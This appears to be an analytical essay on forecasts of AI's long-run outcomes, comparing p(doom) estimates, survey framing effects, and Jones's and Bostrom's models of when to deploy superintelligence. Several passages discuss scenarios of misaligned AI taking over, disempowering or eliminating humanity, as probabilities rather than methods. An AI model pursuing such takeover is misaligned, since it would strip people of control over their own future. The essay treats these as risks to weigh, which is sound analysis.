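Most public estimates by individuals cover only the worst outcome. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times. International Business Times reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said the same month that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, but that nobody knows how to estimate it. Soares told reporters he thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies.

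None of these figures shows whether the person who gave it considers outcomes between extinction and utopia unlikely. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance might expect utopia in the other 90% of cases, or a world much like the present with better computers.

Critics also doubt that these probabilities are meaningful. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction is hard to test, because survival is the likely outcome even if the forecast is right. The figures can at least be checked for consistency, and forecasters can explain what would change their minds. But a more precise figure isn't necessarily a better one. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* revises an estimate that was 3.38% about a year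 earlier.

### Alexander's estimates

Scott Alexander's June 2026 forecasts on Astral Codex Ten are more informative because they cover several kinds of outcome. He starts from the point of no return, after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity, and thinks it would be 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

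If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, Alexander sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential. If every AI that wants to eliminate people succeeds, the calculation is:

- humanity eliminated: 20%
- potential permanently curtailed in some other way: 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%
- neither: 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

However, an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity might not do it. Humans couldn't stop it, by definition, but other AIs might, or it might accept a bargain. If only half of these AIs went through with it, and the 30% applied to all the cases in which humanity survived, the results would be 10%, 27% and 63%. The 30% would probably be too low, since people living under an AI that wanted them gone would be unlikely to have a good future.

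Only part of the 24% is a middle outcome. It includes partly misaligned AIs and AIs that obey an abhorrent regime, which would leave survivors, but also nuclear war and bioweapons that kill everyone before superintelligence arrives. Alexander isn't very gloomy about dictators. He thinks a dictator who was completely secure in a world of abundance would have little reason to be brutal, and that people who settled distant stars would be out of his reach.

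Alexander gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to its inhabitants, and a 20% chance that it will also look like utopia to people today. In the other 20%, only the inhabitants would see a utopia. Superb entertainment might keep them happy while important parts of human life disappear. If all the utopias fall within the 56%, his estimates fit together as follows.

| Outcome | Probability |
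|---|---|
| AIs eliminate humanity | 20% |
| Something else permanently curtails humanity's potential | 24% |
| Neither, but 2100 doesn't look like utopia even to its inhabitants | 16% |
| 2100 looks like utopia only to its inhabitants | 20% |
| 2100 looks like utopia to its inhabitants and to people today | 20% |

Alexander doesn't combine the figures in this way, and the 16% must include some worlds where the decisive moment is still to come in 2100. Even so, his beliefs don't fit the two-outcome claim. The two extremes total 40% if utopia has to satisfy people today and 60% if it only has to satisfy the people living in it, which leaves at least 40% for everything else.

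### How averages create and hide peaks

The average of many people's probabilities can have a different shape from any one person's. Suppose half of a group is certain that AI will be on balance good and the other half is certain that it will be on balance bad. The average has two peaks, but each person expects one moderate result. Now suppose half of the group gives 50% to each extreme and the other half is certain of a neutral result. The average is 25% extremely good, 50% neutral and 25% extremely bad, which has a single peak in the middle even though half of the group thinks only the extremes are possible.

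The 2023 averages limit how common the belief could have been. A believer here is anyone who gave the three middle categories 10% or less in total. If a share *f* of respondents were believers, the average for the middle could be at most 0.1*f* + (1 − *f*). That average was 0.68, so *f* could be at most about 36%. The true share was almost certainly much smaller, because reaching 36% would require everyone else to give the extremes no probability, and 64% of respondents gave some to both.

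Disagreement and uncertainty are easy to confuse in other surveys too. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half from differences between experts. The safety leaders' answers illustrate such differences. The middle half of their estimates of catastrophe ran from 14% to 50%. The most common range was 20% to 29%, and a smaller cluster gave estimates of 50% and above. These clusters are groups of people with similar estimates, so they don't show whether any of those people expect the outcomes themselves to fall into two clusters.

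### Where the categories begin and end

The number of peaks in the 2023 survey depends on how the answers are grouped. With three categories, there are two peaks, at 52% good and 27% bad, with 21% neutral between them, but the same answers have only one peak when they are divided into five categories.

The number of categories may also affect people's answers. Someone with no idea what to expect might give each of the five categories 20%, which would put 60% in the middle three, close to the actual 68%. With only one middle category, the same person would give it 33%. There is some evidence for this effect. When asked only about extinction or disempowerment, AI authors gave it an average of 16.2%. When asked to divide probability among all five categories, they gave "extremely bad" an average of 9%, even though they were now assuming that very capable machines would exist. Some may have counted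 disempowerment as only "on balance bad", but spreading probability across the categories would produce the same gap.

Small changes in wording also have odd effects. Some respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their mean was 19.4%, higher than the 16.2% for all AI-related causes together, which include loss of control. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey's framing of its extinction questions. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that framing can affect answers and cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether they had first seen examples of unlikely events.

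The two end categories are also open-ended. The survey's example of "extremely good" is rapid growth in human flourishing, which could describe a wonderful few decades as easily as a near-perfect future, so some of the 23% may belong in the middle. Some of the middle could also belong near the bottom if outcomes are judged by the value of the long-run future. A world in which people are healthy and content but use almost none of the universe's resources might count as "on balance good" in the survey and yet be nearly worthless on a scale from 0 to 1. Soares's table of seven categories separates these cases. Because the survey doesn't, its 68% is evidence about what happens to people, but very weak evidence about how much of the best possible future they would achieve.

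### One number for extinction and disempowerment

People often reduce their view to a "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published figures from less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include permanent disempowerment. Alexander gives his own p(doom) as 20%, but says it would be 44% if he counted everything that permanently curtails humanity's potential, even though he would expect the same things to happen. He also admits to rounding the 20% figure, partly because people get annoyed at numbers like 18%.

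The safety leaders interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call a future disempowerment if what people want on reflection still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given very different answers.

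Combining takeover and extinction into a single probability also makes intermediate outcomes look less likely than people think they are. A commenter under the survey estimated a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years and mostly agreed with Greenblatt, who thinks about a quarter of takeovers end in extinction. Together these figures imply roughly a 9% chance of takeover followed by extinction and a 26% chance of takeover with survivors. A single p(doom) of 35% makes all of this look like the worst outcome. For the people alive at the time, nearly three-quarters of it is an intermediate outcome, which should hardly ever happen if the two-outcome claim is correct.

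## Economic models with a singularity and an extinction branch

Whether to build superintelligence depends on how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, and Nick Bostrom have each built models that combine these two factors. Both mostly assume that building it ends in either success or extinction, so their models show how the two-outcome claim affects the decision.

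### Four lines on a chart

A chart in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, 2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, shows why such a model is necessary. It plots American income per person since 1870 and extends it to 2050 in four ways. The percentages for 2050 below follow from the paper's growth rates.

| Line | What happens | Income per person in 2050 |
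|---|---|---|
| Past trend | Growth continues at 1.9% a year | 63% above 2024 |
| Modest boost | AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade | 68% above 2024 |
| Benign singularity | Machines become able to produce everything | Rises without any clear limit |
| Extinction | Machines turn against people and wipe them out | Zero |

The chart first appeared in June 2025 and spread widely in policy and investment circles, according to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*. Wynne and Derr give no probabilities, but they say there is little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either extreme, and they call the modest boost more reasonable. That boost is the lowest of Goldman Sachs's estimates, which run up to 3 points a year. Even 3 extra points a year for a decade would leave incomes only about a third above the trend. But Wynne and Derr's judgment is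 about the economy up to 2050, so someone could share it and still think that superintelligence, if it came, would lead to one of the extremes.

Averaging the four lines would not help anyone decide what to do. If income becomes infinite in a singularity, even a one-in-a-million chance of one makes expected income infinite, so someone who cared only about expected income would accept almost any risk of extinction.

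### When to stop running the AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, avoids this by replacing income with utility, a measure of how much people benefit from a given level of consumption. In the paper's simplest model, society chooses how many years, *T*, to run a powerful AI. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate *g*, and each year there is a probability *d* that the AI kills everyone. If humanity survives, society switches the AI off after *T* years and consumption stays at the level it has reached.

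Jones also needs the value of a year of life, *v*, measured in years of consumption. A typical American figure is $250,000 for a year of life, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6.

Running the AI for one more year gains *g* and risks losing *d* × *v*, so society should stop when the two are equal. That moment comes because *v* rises as people get richer and have more to lose. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption does the same amount of good. After *T* years the value of life has then risen from *v* to *v* + *gT*. Setting *d*(*v* + *gT*) equal to *g* gives

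*T* = 1/*d* − *v*/*g*.

If *g* is 10%, *d* is 1% and *v* is 6, then *T* is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Consumption grows by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55. The chance of surviving all 40 years is *e*^(−0.4), or 67%, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

If *d* is 2%, the formula gives −10 years, so society should never switch the AI on. The result becomes negative when *d* exceeds *g*/*v*, or about 1.7% a year. Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up", and no forecaster could reliably tell 1% from 2%. The model is therefore more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for finding it.

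### When extra consumption matters less

Logarithmic utility may overstate the benefit of great wealth. Economists use γ (gamma) to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and logarithmic utility sets it to 1. Jones repeats the calculation for higher values of γ, keeping *g* at 10% and *d* at 1%.

| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Best time to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
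|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One half | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | One quarter | 4.5 years | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | One eighth | 2.4 years | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

The answer changes so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, the utility of consuming *c* is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. An average American therefore already has 86% of the maximum utility from consumption, and utopia would add only a little more.

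Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble, in which the AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds. Success may bring 10% growth or a singularity with infinite consumption. It may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity and longer lives |
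|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% | 27% |

If utility would otherwise stay at 6 forever, reaching 7 would be worth an extinction risk of up to one in seven, or 14%. But consumption would also grow by 2% a year without AI, moving utility towards the same ceiling, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%. When γ is exactly 1, utility has no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing.

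### When AI also lengthens life

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than a singularity does. Extra consumption soon stops mattering, but in the model an extra year of life is worth as much to someone who expects 200 years as to someone who expects 100. Medical progress also offsets the danger directly, because both change the chance of being alive.

Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, and gives less weight to later dates. Giving future people more weight makes society more cautious if AI doesn't lengthen life. In one of Jones's examples, with γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk for a singularity from 7% to 3%. But if AI halves the death rate, giving them more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

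This happens because future generations would live longer too, and because Jones keeps the birth rate the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. With the discount rate Jones chooses, success would make the whole future about 11 times as valuable, so a one-in-eleven chance of success is enough to justify risking it. The calculation assumes that the death rate would never fall without this AI, which is hard to believe over the thousands of years that contribute most of the value.

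### Bostrom's risky surgery

Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds this possibility to Jones's model and, after correcting an error in the code in 2025, finds that a pause is best in some cases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines waiting in more detail, but counts only the interests of people alive now.

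Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone alive will die without it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies about 1,400 more years of life. If launching superintelligence carries a probability *x* of immediate extinction, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* must be below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, *x* would have to be below 33%.

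This compares launching now with never launching, but waiting is often better than either because safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 18% and raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, which cancels out roughly all of the 2-point gain, so waiting much longer makes no sense. Bostrom's equations imply that people should launch when the risk is below the following thresholds.

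| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research is very slow, people should launch superhuman AI despite a 69% chance of extinction, because most of them would die of something else before the research reduced that risk much. Giving less weight to later years of life generally lengthens the optimal wait before launch, while a better quality of life after launch shortens it.

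Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study it directly. If so, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Most proposals for delay would instead slow development. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less cooperative countries.

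### Whose interests count

Maxipok, Bostrom's earlier advice to put avoiding existential catastrophe first, gave equal weight to all the people who might ever live. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reaches a very different conclusion by leaving out people who don't exist yet. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this choice and worries, in *Full speed ahead!*, that policymakers will treat the results as advice, even though Bostrom can say that they only follow from one moral perspective. Bostrom has said in the paper's online discussion that this perspective isn't necessarily correct but may be one component of a better view.

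Even a little concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. One commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those who come later. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, they should wait 11 years instead of 8 months. They would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

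Participants in the same discussion disagreed about how much of this concern people have. One pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and longer for nuclear waste. Another replied that emissions keep rising, people are having fewer children, and people in a psychology study did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that risks to humanity's existence deserve so much more moral weight than ordinary risks.

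A model that leaves out future people also can't distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of a randomly chosen 97% of people, because both have the same effect on average life expectancy. A commenter argued that most people would be horrified by a deal that killed 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, although it would at least leave survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that the simple model only shows when life expectancy rises, and that deliberately killing people may be wrong for other reasons. Jones's model has the same feature, and Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse and accept less risk.

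The living don't all have the same interests either. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should usually prefer an earlier launch. Similarly, in Jones's formula, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American has a *v* of about 3.7 with logarithmic utility, so the best choice for them is to run the AI for 63 years instead of 40. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be best for humanity. Häggström thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

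Several commenters also doubted that the choice is between superintelligence and an ordinary lifespan, since narrower AI tools or other medical research might extend life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

### Adding a third outcome

If success and extinction are the only possible outcomes, the choice depends on a single probability once people have decided how much they value each outcome. One probability is not enough if there is also a substantial chance of comfortable disempowerment, in which people live long and pleasant lives but are no longer in control.

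Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence has a 50% chance of bringing utopia, a 30% chance of comfortable disempowerment and a 20% chance of extinction. Utopia is worth 1, extinction is worth 0 and holding back is worth 0.6. If comfortable disempowerment is worth *m*, building has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.3*m*, which is more than the 0.6 from holding back only if *m* is above one third.

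| Opinion of comfortable disempowerment | *m* | Expected value of building | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good as utopia | 0.9 | 0.77 | Build |
| A third as good as utopia | 0.33 | 0.60 | Either |
| Nearly worthless | 0.05 | 0.52 | Hold back |
| Worse than extinction | −0.5 | 0.35 | Hold back |

People who agree on every probability, including p(doom), can therefore still disagree about what to do, because they may give *m* different values.

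If the two-outcome claim were true, they could ignore *m*. Suppose the chance of disempowerment were only 2% and the chance of utopia 78%. Building would then be worth between 0.78 and 0.80 for any *m* from 0 to 1, so anyone who valued holding back at 0.6 would build. With the original probabilities, *m* matters for anyone who values holding back between 0.5 and 0.8.

The value of *m* depends on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about living people might put it at 0.9, while someone who cares about the long-run future, and thinks its value is proportional to the resources people use well, might put it near 0. For the second person, holding back could be worth 0.6 if it meant waiting until the chance of utopia was 60%, even if everyone now alive died first.

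Neither Jones nor Bostrom gives any value to humans being in control. In Jones's model with γ at 2, disempowered people who consumed as much as Americans do today would score 6 out of a possible 7. Bostrom points out that the 97% limit applies only to extinction, and that the acceptable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100% because such an AI might not kill everyone. Even if a takeover were certain and killed half of humanity (Greenblatt's estimate for the average takeover), launching would raise average life expectancy if the survivors could expect to live more than 80 further years.

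That result is reassuring only if life under the AI is worth living. One commenter thought Bostrom had neglected fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls an obedient superintelligence. If that happened, the extra centuries of life that justify the gamble in Bostrom's model would make the outcome worse.
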